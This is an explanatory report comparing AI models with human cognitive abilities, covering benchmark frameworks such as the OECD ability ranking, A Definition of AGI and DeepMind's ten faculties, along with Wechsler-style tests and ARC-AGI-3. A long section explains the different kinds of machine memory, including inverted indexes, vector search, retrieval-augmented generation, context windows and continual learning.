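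AI specialists then marked the abilities that each benchmark required. To estimate how much research each benchmark attracted, Tolan and colleagues counted how often it appeared in an archive of AI papers, news and blogs. An occupation's exposure is the sum, over the 14 abilities, of its relative need for the ability times the research on that ability:

exposure = *w*₁ × *a*₁ + *w*₂ × *a*₂ + … + *w*₁₄ × *a*₁₄

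The needs (*w*) add up to 1 for every occupation. Suppose research intensity (*a*) is 0.8 for vision and 0.1 for handling objects. Someone who only screens images for offensive content scores 0.8. A surgeon who needs vision and handling equally scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.45, even though surgery requires excellent eyesight.

Five abilities drew the most research between 2008 and 2018: visual processing, attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Understanding other minds and metacognition, which means judging one's own abilities and limits, drew almost none. Attention and search includes picking out things that meet given criteria from among others, which is close to flexibility of closure, so the result gives some support to that ability's high place in the OECD ranking. Memory isn't among the five, although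 the OECD ranking puts memorisation second. However, the definitions differ, as Tolan and colleagues require the storage of new memories for later use and allow that storage to be in notebooks and databases.

Tolan and colleagues acknowledge that research intensity does not measure progress, because researchers tend to neglect both solved problems and hopeless ones. The data also end before the rise of large language models. The framework therefore shows where researchers were working, but it can't establish which abilities machines matched first.

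### From eighteen capabilities to eight

Prunty and colleagues went further in August 2026 by estimating the abilities of particular AI models. They began with 18 capabilities from psychology and cognitive science, and wrote a guide for rating, from 0 to 5, how much of each capability a test question demands. They used two language models, from OpenAI and Google, to rate more than 19,000 questions from 22 existing benchmarks.

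The two raters hardly agreed about attention and inhibitory control, or about prospective memory (remembering to do something planned), so Prunty and colleagues dropped both, leaving 16 capabilities. They then merged capabilities whose demands tended to rise and fall together across questions, because it would be hard to tell from a model's answers which of them it lacked. Episodic memory (for past events), semantic memory (for facts), language and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight) stayed separate. The other 12 formed four groups.

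| Merged capability | What it combines |
|---|---|
| Social cognition | Understanding other minds, perceiving emotions |
| Instrumental reasoning | Causal reasoning, seeing what things can be used for |
| Information integration and control | Working memory, cognitive flexibility, metacognition, pattern recognition |
| Action planning and simulation | Planning, procedural memory, imagining outcomes, spatial reasoning |

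The groups reflect how people wrote the benchmark questions. Prunty and colleagues didn't check whether models that are good at planning are also good at procedural memory. Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of the study, had complained that human lists group different abilities together because they coincide in people. The study may have a similar problem if it groups abilities together because they appear in the same test questions.

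This result is a problem for any ranking with a single entry for memory. The original 18 capabilities included five kinds of memory. Two remain separate, two are now in different groups, and one no longer appears. Pattern recognition, the listed capability closest to closure, is grouped with working memory and metacognition, so the final profile can't show when a model matches people at closure.

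Prunty and colleagues estimate each capability from the questions a model gets right. For each capability a question requires, they subtract the demand from the model's level to get a margin, *m*. They combine the margins as follows:

*z* = *α* − ln(mean of e^(−*m*))

A higher *z* means a better chance of a correct answer, and *α* is a constant shared by all the models. The formula gives shortfalls extra weight. If a model exceeds one demand by 2 and falls short of another by 1, its average margin is 0.5, but the formula gives −0.36 when *α* is zero. The chance of success is then about 41%, compared with 62% if the margins were averaged.

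To check the method, the team simulated 20 test-takers with known capabilities and tried to estimate those capabilities from their answers. The correlations between true and estimated levels ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the capability. But the simulated test-takers answered according to the same formula the team used to analyse them, so the check shows that the calculation works if the formula is right. Prunty and colleagues say it doesn't establish whether real models follow the formula.

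They then asked 410 employees which capabilities mattered most for their main work activities, and used the answers to score how well six AI models suited each activity. They did not test whether the profiles predicted success on workplace tasks. The scores compare the models with one another and are not probabilities of success. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, so a single overall score would have identified the best of the six models as well as the detailed profiles did.

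The employees' answers may also be a poor guide to what a machine needs. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning and procedural memory, whereas AI models often succeed by statistical pattern matching. A model could therefore do the work well even if it scored low on the capabilities that people find essential.

### What would settle the dispute

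The critics establish that a high score on a human test doesn't show that a machine has the human ability, but this doesn't rule out comparing machines with people. If a program and a hundred inspectors examine the same circuit boards and the program finds more of the defects with no more false alarms, it is better at that task, whether or not measurement invariance holds. Sühr and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be informative about what models can do.

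Without invariance, though, the result may not carry over to other tasks. An employer who knows that an inspector spots defects unusually quickly can reasonably expect the same person to check invoices quickly, because those skills tend to go together in people. The same inference about a program needs separate evidence. Anyone ranking abilities makes that inference whenever they treat success on a few tests as a match for everything O\*NET calls perceptual speed.

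Tolan and colleagues and Prunty and colleagues establish that abilities can connect AI tests with work that the tests don't resemble, but neither team has shown that the connection is accurate. A direct test would be to measure many models on some of the tasks that require an ability, then use the results to predict how they do on new tasks that require it. The list of abilities would be worth using if these predictions were clearly better than predictions from each model's overall score, even if the list looked quite different from the human one. If they were no better, separate dates for AI to match people at memorisation and closure would have little practical use.

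## How AI models score across the whole range of abilities

Researchers have scored AI models on lists of human abilities despite doubts about whether those lists fit machines. In the broadest attempt so far, *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities adapted from the CHC model. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the level of its cognitive abilities. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, so comparing them gives a rough idea of the order in which AI has matched human abilities.

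### Ten abilities with ten points each

Every ability carries 10 points, so the total is also a percentage.

| Ability | Example of what a model has to do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
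| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Work out the rule behind a series of patterns | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a short list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number from two days earlier | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a recorded talk | 0 | 6 |
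| Speed | Quickly find every "x" in a passage | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability consists of narrower ones, and a model usually earns points for these by reaching a fixed standard. For example, a model earns both points for arithmetic if it correctly answers more than 95% of a well-known set of word problems, provided it hasn't memorised the answers. In science, it earns one point if it is proficient in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and two points if it is proficient in at least two.

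Only some of the standards compare the model directly with people. For inductive reasoning, Hendrycks and colleagues use puzzles in which the test-taker completes a grid of patterns. A model gets no points for scoring below the human median, one point for reaching the median, and two for reaching the 90th percentile. They score the puzzles once in words and once in pictures, for up to four points in total.

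Fixed standards don't show how close a model came to meeting them. Visual reasoning is worth two points, and a model gets both only if it scores above 80% on each of five benchmarks, which include reading clock faces and working out how a flat shape folds into a cube. Otherwise it gets neither. A model with 95% on four of them and 79% on the fifth would get zero, the same as a model that can't process images at all. GPT-5 got zero, but that score doesn't show how far behind people it was.

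Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is one of several reasonable choices. They give no extra weight to reasoning on unfamiliar problems because, although it predicts how well people do on most other cognitive tests, they don't assume that this holds for AI. The total depends just as much on how they divide the abilities. Averaging the three memory abilities into one, and weighting the resulting eight abilities equally, would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 65%. Averaging knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics into one ability instead would lower it to 47%.

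*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects more broadly to the total because an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so it can hide the one ability that holds a system back. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because the model scored zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend publishing all ten scores and not just the total. These disputes do not affect a model's score on any single ability, so the separate scores are more useful than the total for determining which abilities came first.

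### What changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5

Reasoning rose most, by seven points, while mathematics and auditory processing each rose by six. Long-term storage, retrieval and speed did not rise.

Judging by the level reached, general knowledge came close to the human standard first. Reading, writing and mathematics then reached it, and reasoning was not far behind. The abilities that rose most from GPT-4 to GPT-5 were not necessarily the first that AI matched. General knowledge rose by only one point because GPT-4 was already close to the maximum. In hearing and vision, GPT-4 started from zero because the version scored could not process sound or pictures, so much of GPT-5's gain came from adding new kinds of input.

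Both models scored zero on long-term storage because neither retained what it had learned. The tests take place in a new session, typically after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and the model may not use external tools. For retrieval, both models earned four of the six points for producing ideas and words fluently, but none of the four for avoiding invented facts, which required an error rate below 5% on a test of factual questions. For speed, both got full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic, and nothing for the other seven items, which include searching for a target and comparing things.

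In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so evidence about newer models has to come from other tests.

### Words before pictures

The Wechsler scale is a widely used intelligence test for adults on which the average score is 100. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, adapted parts of it for six models from the time of GPT-4, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. The models scored between 114 and 145 for verbal comprehension and between 139 and 150 for working memory. For perceptual reasoning, which involves patterns and pictures, five of the six scored below 60, lower than 99% of people. The sixth, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81, at the 10th percentile.

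Many of these scores were at the top or bottom of the scale, so they could not show further progress. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore wrote harder tests and gave them to six successive Google Gemini models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of them, from oldest to newest.

| Test | 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Putting numbers in order | 61 | 100 | 100 |
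| Puzzles about balancing scales, in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Puzzles about balancing scales, in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing a pattern | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |

The two sets of puzzles about scales use the same mathematics, but the models solved most of the written puzzles a generation before most of the picture puzzles. The newest model does equally well on both. This supports Hernández-Orallo's warning that forecasts may need more than one date for when machines will match a single human ability.

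The models' vision lagged behind their language but was catching up. In tests by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, the score for finding missing parts of pictures rose from 53% to 80% with the newest models. The test has only 49 pictures, but a rise that large is unlikely to be chance. This makes it hard to accept the researchers' conclusion that the models' grasp of how pictures fit together remained "largely stagnant", or their suggestion that more data and computing power may not be enough to fix it.

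No people took the harder tests, so these scores show the order in which the models improved, but not when they matched people. The study also has no score for processing speed, because it left out the Wechsler tests that require using the hands.

### Reasoning and mathematics in 2026

GPT-5 lost three of its ten points for reasoning, two for induction and one for adaptation. The adaptation test requires sorting cards by an unstated rule and noticing when the rule changes. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test of a similar ability, is a set of simple games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what each game's controls do and what counts as winning.

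Every leading model tested on an interactive reasoning benchmark scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% in its best run.

The human results come from about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra matches people here in a fairly strong sense, because the games were new and the score depends on how quickly the player learns. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work.

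Astra's score also depended heavily on its harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. With the standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. The 99.9% score came from a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. At a low setting for reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other, so a test of reasoning can also partly measure memory.

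People are still much cheaper than AI models. ARC Prize spent almost $19,000 on Astra's best run. At the rates it paid its human players, including a $5 bonus for each completed game, the same money would have paid for more than a thousand attempts by people.

In mathematics, AI models are compared with the world's experts. In 2026, an AI model disproved the Erdős conjecture, and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Every expert who had tried these problems had failed, so AI has passed expert level on them. A year earlier, GPT-5 earned full marks on problems that required only competition algebra and university calculus.

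Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, launched Humanity's First Exam to check whether models answer 544 simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The exam tests the opposite end of the range from two famous results that show what AI can do at its best. Google DeepMind also offered $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks that leading models still get wrong, so it evidently expects that some remain.

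### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind proposed a different division of cognition in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also lists ten abilities, called faculties, but draws on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as test scores. The table compares this list with the one in *A Definition of AGI*.

| DeepMind faculty | What it covers | Closest abilities in *A Definition of AGI* |
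|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | Visual and auditory processing, reading |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Writing, parts of visual and auditory processing |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | None of its own |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Long-term memory storage |
| Memory | Keeping facts, events and skills | General knowledge, long-term storage and retrieval |
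| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions, calculating | Reasoning, mathematics |
| Metacognition | Knowing what one knows and checking one's work | Partly retrieval, through the test for invented facts |
| Executive functions | Planning, self-control, working memory | Reasoning, working memory |
| Problem solving | Combining other faculties to solve a problem | Reasoning, mathematics |
| Social cognition | Understanding people and responding suitably | Parts of reasoning, knowledge and visual processing |

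Which ability AI seems best at depends on the list of abilities used. Mathematics ties for the highest score in *A Definition of AGI*, but DeepMind's scheme splits it between reasoning and problem solving, where weaker skills could lower the scores.

The memory score changes even more. DeepMind's memory faculty includes knowledge of facts, for which GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10. Averaging that with its 0 for storage and 4 for retrieval gives a middling 4.3. Burnell and colleagues would also count failing to take in new facts as a weakness in learning, and only losing them later as a weakness in memory.

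DeepMind's list of faculties leaves out speed. Burnell and colleagues think speed depends too much on hardware and network connections, an objection similar to Kyllonen's. They would still record how long a system takes on every test, since a self-driving car, for example, must identify a hazard in time to avoid it.

Their proposed comparison with people has three steps:

1. Give the AI system many tests of each faculty, using questions that nobody has published, and have an independent party check the results.
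2. Give the same tests, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

Reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms would show differences in ability that a pass mark does not. A system that scored below the sample's median on any of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real work.

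DeepMind does not appear to have published such a profile of a real model. The three in the paper describe hypothetical systems. One obstacle is a shortage of tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Until those tests exist and people have taken them, nobody can rank all ten faculties.

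In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes building simple games whose goals or rules change partway through. In one, a small Claude model had spent five days of game time building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then kept building. Five human testers found a second set of games trivial, though some leading models struggled with the tests. Five testers are far from a representative sample, and zxsimon doubts that scores on such games are very informative about real work.

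### The observed order against the predictions

The table sets the GPT-4 and GPT-5 scores beside the OECD ranking. It pairs eleven of the ranked abilities with the closest items in *A Definition of AGI*.

| OECD place | O\*NET ability | Closest item | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information ordering | Sorting and changing short lists | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | Memorisation | Long-term memory storage | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
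| 3 | Perceptual speed | Quick searching and comparing | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 4–5 | Speed and flexibility of closure | Visual reasoning | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 9 | Deductive reasoning | Deduction | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 13 | Inductive reasoning | Induction | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 14 | Number facility | Quick arithmetic | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 15 | Mathematical reasoning | Mathematics | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
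| 20 | Written comprehension | Reading | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 23 | Written expression | Writing | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Information ordering's score is consistent with its first place in the OECD ranking, but the next four abilities all score zero, while the abilities near the bottom have full scores. The ranking is nearly backwards if it is read as the order in which AI matches human abilities. This is mainly a problem for people who have used the list as a forecast, which Georgieff and Hyee did not do.

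Some of the zeros are weaker evidence than others. Closure is only one part of visual reasoning, so GPT-5 may have lost those points by misreading clocks rather than by failing at closure. The scores also cover only general-purpose models, and a specialised program on an assembly line might compare parts far faster than GPT-5 or any person.

The AI experts' forecasts for mathematics were more accurate in one survey than in another. Duckworth and colleagues' respondents linked number facility and mathematical reasoning with easy automation, which fits the scores. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to take more than a decade to produce publishable theorems, and were badly wrong. The bottlenecks that Frey and Osborne named are harder to judge. Finding a disproof that mathematicians had missed for 80 years surely takes originality, so originality no longer looks like a bottleneck in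 mathematics. GPT-5 also got full marks for working out what other people believe, but it was answering written questions, which is very different from negotiating with someone.

Of the predictions from underlying causes, the one based on plentiful data fits best. Models did well at knowledge, reading and writing early, and Hendrycks and colleagues also link the models' strengths to the abundance of training material. Models kept improving at mathematics past the human level because its answers can be checked. The evolutionary argument correctly predicts that models would do well at mathematics before vision. But it doesn't explain why GPT-5 got full marks for speech recognition and only half marks for induction, since understanding speech is presumably the older ability and should therefore be harder to match.

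Memorisation is the clearest failed prediction, because the OECD ranking and most of the underlying causes suggested AI would match it early. Under those predictions, a computer could supply memory with a disk and an index, but the test for long-term storage forbids external tools. Hendrycks and colleagues defend this ban by arguing that search tools and very long inputs only hide a model's inability to learn from experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and let people use the same tools. They concede that if a system can search the internet, a question about history no longer tests its memory.

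## Whether machines have matched human memory

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, yet a cheap laptop can store the text of a whole library and find a sentence in it. This is possible because "memory" in a machine can mean at least four things. The OECD ranking places memorisation second, which looks right for only some of these meanings.

| Kind of machine memory | Where the information is | Closest human ability |
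|---|---|---|
| Exact storage and lookup | Files or a database outside the model | Recalling something word for word |
| Facts in the weights | The numbers that training adjusts in a model | General knowledge |
| Working memory | The context window | Holding a list in mind while using it |
| Lasting memory of new experience | Changed weights, or notes that grow with use | Learning on the job |

A model's weights normally stay fixed once people start using it. The context window is the text a model can take into account while it writes an answer, including the question, any supplied documents and the answer so far. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) divides the memory of AI systems in much the same way.

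### How an index finds a word

Suppose a landlord's computer holds three short documents:

- A: The lease ends in March.
- B: The tenant repaired the boiler in March.
- C: The boiler inspection is overdue.

To build an inverted index, a program reads each document once, lists every different word in alphabetical order, and writes next to each word the documents that contain it.

| Word | Documents |
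|---|---|
| boiler | B, C |
| ends | A |
| in | A, B |
| inspection | C |
| is | C |
| lease | A |
| March | A, B |
| overdue | C |
| repaired | B |
| tenant | B |
| the | A, B, C |

To find "boiler", the program starts in the middle of the list, at "lease". "Boiler" comes earlier in the alphabet, so the program ignores "lease" and everything after it, then tries the middle of what remains, "in". The third word it tries is "boiler", whose entry lists documents B and C. A search for "boiler" and "March" together looks up both words and keeps the only document on both lists, B.

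Without the index, the program would have to compare "boiler" with all 17 words in the documents. The saving is small here but much larger for big collections. A million documents of 500 words each contain 500 million words to scan, while finding a word in an index of a million different words takes at most 20 comparisons, because each comparison halves the number of words left to check. But the program has to build the index and update it whenever a document changes.

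An index of this kind matches only the exact words searched for. A landlord who searches for "heating" finds nothing, although two of the documents are about the boiler.

### Searching by meaning

Vector search deals with this problem by turning each text into a vector, or list of numbers. A model trained for the purpose gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. For vectors of two numbers, a common measure of similarity is

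similarity = (*a*₁ × *b*₁ + *a*₂ × *b*₂) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Suppose the question "Is the heating safe?" gets the vector (4, 3), and documents A, B and C get (0, 5), (5, 0) and (3, 4). All four vectors have a length of 5. The similarity between the question and document C is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ 25, or 0.96, compared with 0.80 for B and 0.60 for A. The search therefore puts the overdue inspection first, even though that document contains neither "heating" nor "safe". Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

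*SemaClaw* (2026), which describes the design of a personal AI assistant, notes that vector search is somewhat less precise at exact matching. A search for invoice 4417 may return invoice 4471, because the two texts mean nearly the same thing.

A language model can draw on stored documents through retrieval-augmented generation:

1. A program splits the documents into passages and stores a vector for each one.
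2. When a question arrives, the program turns it into a vector too and picks the few most similar passages.
3. It copies those passages into the context window, next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer based on everything in the window.

*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) points out that the stored material affects the answer only through the retrieved text, and that the model's weights don't change. If the search picks the wrong passages, the model answers without the right ones.

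Searching by meaning can also produce false memories, much as human recall does. In the Deese-Roediger-McDermott test, people study lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and later say which words they saw. Many are sure they saw "sleep", which wasn't on the list. The usual explanation, according to *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), is that people store the gist of a list. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) reports the same test on a vector database, which accepted a word if its vector was close enough to a stored one. At a setting where it accepted no unrelated words, the database accepted 58% of the related words that weren't on the lists, compared with about 55% for people.

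An inverted index can't make this mistake, because a word either has an entry or doesn't. Conventional computers surpassed people at exact storage and lookup decades ago.

### Facts in the weights

The American general-knowledge questions in the Wechsler intelligence test, such as who was the first president of the United States, allow a direct comparison between people and the facts in a model's weights. Google researchers Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave these questions to ten language models in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* and scored the answers against the norms for people in their late twenties. Nine models got the highest possible score and the tenth was one point below it, which put all ten above 99% of people.

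The smallest model, Gemini Nano, was among the nine, but it scored in the bottom 1% on a subtest of explaining how two things are alike, and at the 2nd percentile for vocabulary. Very few people have such a profile. As Hernández-Orallo warned, a machine can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people.

The general-knowledge questions were also fairly easy for programs trained on so much public text. They don't show how often a model invents an answer when it lacks the fact. A year later, GPT-5 still earned no points for avoiding invented facts. A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training, so it can't name the winner of last week's election without a search tool.

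Machines match people at general knowledge, but this only weakly supports ranking memorisation high, because tests of memorisation use new and arbitrary material.

### Working memory in the context window

The same Google study included the Wechsler subtests of working memory. These involve repeating digits forwards, backwards and in numerical order, solving spoken arithmetic problems, and sorting a mixture of letters and numbers. Nine of the ten models scored at or above the 99.5th percentile, while Gemini Nano scored at the 37th. Nano could repeat nine digits forwards, the test's maximum, but only three backwards.

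The conditions favored the models. A person hears the digits once and has to remember them, whereas the models had the digits in their context windows while they answered. A person who could read the digits off a sheet of paper would also do very well. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that some of their adaptations gave the models this advantage.

A newer study has the same difficulty but shows how much it matters. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks. One task was to track who lives in which city as people move, and another was to learn a map and then answer questions about routes. The models came close to the maximum on all ten tasks. Every model could repeat 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88.

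Wang and colleagues wanted models that forget as people do, for uses such as predicting what a student will remember from a lesson. Telling the models to imitate a person with a limited memory mostly failed. The researchers had more success when they made a model summarise the material in four notes and answer only from those, which brought digit span scores much closer to human ones. The models' advantage therefore came largely from being able to go back to the original text.

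Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Some language models use earlier text in two ways: through attention, which can access any earlier word, and through a compressed running summary. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) limited four such models to the summary and gave them the false-memory test. Between 45% and 99% of the time, the models wrongly identified related words as having been on the list.

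A model may not use text well even when the text is in its context window. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open-weight models with human results from earlier studies.

| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating nine digits forwards (correct) | 33% | 75% |
| Repeating three digits backwards (correct) | 96% | 61% |
| Wrongly reporting that a letter matches the one two places earlier | 7% | 33% |

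Some of these models were tiny, and 51 of the 54 had to answer without working through the problem first. But size doesn't fully explain the false matches, because the larger models also made them more often than people did. The letters stayed in view, so the models had no trouble holding the information. They failed to compare it correctly, or perhaps misunderstood the task.

### When the context is as long as several books

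A model's context window can now hold far more text than any list in a psychological test. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a model might do with that much text. Recall means finding a fact stated in the text. State tracking means following a long series of changes, for example to work out which cup hides a ball after thousands of swaps. Pattern learning means working out a tendency from many examples, such as a chess player's style from past games.

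Researchers tested leading commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of 512,000 tokens (words or parts of words), as much text as several novels. The models were close to perfect at recall, but when they had to keep track of cups, piles of coins or orders in a market, they often did no better than a crude strategy such as guessing. They also tended to be worse at learning patterns from very long inputs, although more examples should make this easier.

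The models would do better in normal use than these results suggest, because Yen and colleagues told them not to use computer code and limited how long they could reason. A short program can track any number of cups. Yen and colleagues also didn't test people on these tasks. They say that a person with enough time could do every state-tracking task perfectly, which is true, but few people would have the patience.

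Models recall information less reliably in practice than their near-perfect scores suggest. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that when 26 models answered questions about documents, their accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points as the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and most of them invented more answers. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made the least use of evidence near the middle of the context. People who study a list also tend to remember the beginning and end best, although, unlike the models, they can't look at the list again while recalling it.

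Leading models beat people by a wide margin on the tests psychologists use for working memory. They are much less reliable at keeping track of information through a long sequence of changes, which is a large part of what working memory is for.

### Learning from experience

A person usually gets better at a new job within a month, but a language model with fixed weights begins every session with the same abilities. Developers could in principle keep training the model on its experience, a form of continual learning. However, *Prosaic Continual Learning* explains that this usually either damages earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting, or allows only very small changes. Most systems therefore store their experience as text, either in the context window or in notes outside the model.

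*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this works. In one of its six series of related problems, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The system can make up to 15 trial searches per question and scores higher for using fewer. Partway through, many of the names change, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

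A strong model might do well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues ran each system both with and without its history. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

gain = (score with history − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average gain, 25.4%, with its whole history in the context window. With a notepad instead, it gained 18.2%. Some systems stuck to early conclusions even after feedback showed that those conclusions were wrong.

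Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. This conclusion is a little too strong, because GPT-5.4 gained 20.2% with one such system, Mem0, and 20.1% with its plain history. They also have no human scores, so it is unclear how far a 25% gain is from what a person would achieve.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to ordinary work. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks for 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and a system has to pass each level to reach the next, using what it learned earlier. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's coding tool, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks when it had one chance to correct each failed attempt.

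Those figures don't establish a failure to learn, although they may look like one. A system with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 46% of all levels and complete 24% of the tasks, because failing one level prevents it from attempting the rest. The results are therefore compatible with a system whose performance neither improves nor declines. If later levels are harder, even maintaining the same pass rate might require some learning.

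Experts disagree about how soon this will change. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and that OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The tests published this year don't support Douglas's prediction. However, GPT-6 Astra scored much better on unfamiliar games when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which suggests that newer models make good use of a history within one session.

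### An assistant with perfect notes

Suppose an office assistant built on a language model keeps notes of every meeting. When a manager asks what last month's budget meeting decided, it quotes its note that the finance director will reject any budget that doesn't set aside 5% for overruns. A week later, the manager asks it to draft a budget for a new project, and it leaves out the 5%, as it did the month before. When it searched its notes, it didn't find that one because the request didn't resemble it closely enough.

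One view is that the notes are memory and the assistant just searches them poorly. People rely on notes too, and nobody says that a doctor who checks a patient's chart has no memory of the patient. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) draws on the psychologist Donald Norman, who observed that a written list changes the task from recalling the items to recognising which ones matter. The same change helps a model if the search finds the right entry. Here the manager could solve the problem by adding the 5% rule to instructions that the assistant reads before every budget. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could together work much like learning on the job.

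An experiment with a simulated robot arm supports this view. In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) had a model guide the arm towards a cube and write down lessons after each attempt. Training another copy of the model on behaviour that included these lessons raised its success rate by only one percentage point, compared with training on the actions alone. Letting a trained copy look up the lessons, with pictures, raised its success rate by 34 points. That comparison was exploratory, but a preregistered one also favoured lookup, by 23 points. On a harder task the benefit was six points, which could be chance. Tu tried only one training recipe, so the results don't rule out storing experience in a model's weights.

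Xu and colleagues take the opposite view and compare such notes to a diary. A lesson in a diary helps only if its owner thinks to consult it, while someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it anywhere. They call a model with growing notes and fixed weights a "frozen novice". In a classic study, physics novices grouped problems by appearance, such as those with sloping surfaces, while experts grouped them by the principle needed to solve them. Xu and colleagues argue that becoming an expert means reorganising knowledge, not just storing more examples.

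They back this up with some mathematics. Suppose a shop has 100 discount codes and its own rule for what happens when a customer combines any two of them. There are 100 × 99 ÷ 2, or 4,950, possible pairs. The assistant gets a pair right if its notes contain that pair, and otherwise has to work out the answer from similar cases. If it succeeds at that 60% of the time, the number of pairs (*n*) it needs in its notes to be right 90% of the time overall is

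*n* ≥ (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) × 4,950

or 3,713. A model that learned the rule itself might need far fewer examples, because the number would depend on how complicated the rule is and not on how many pairs there are.

The argument depends on the 60% figure. If the model can infer the rule from a few retrieved examples and get 90% of new pairs right, it doesn't need the other notes, and Xu and colleagues say their result no longer applies. They also acknowledge that they haven't compared the two approaches on a leading model with equal computing power. In the budget example, one written sentence could state the rule.

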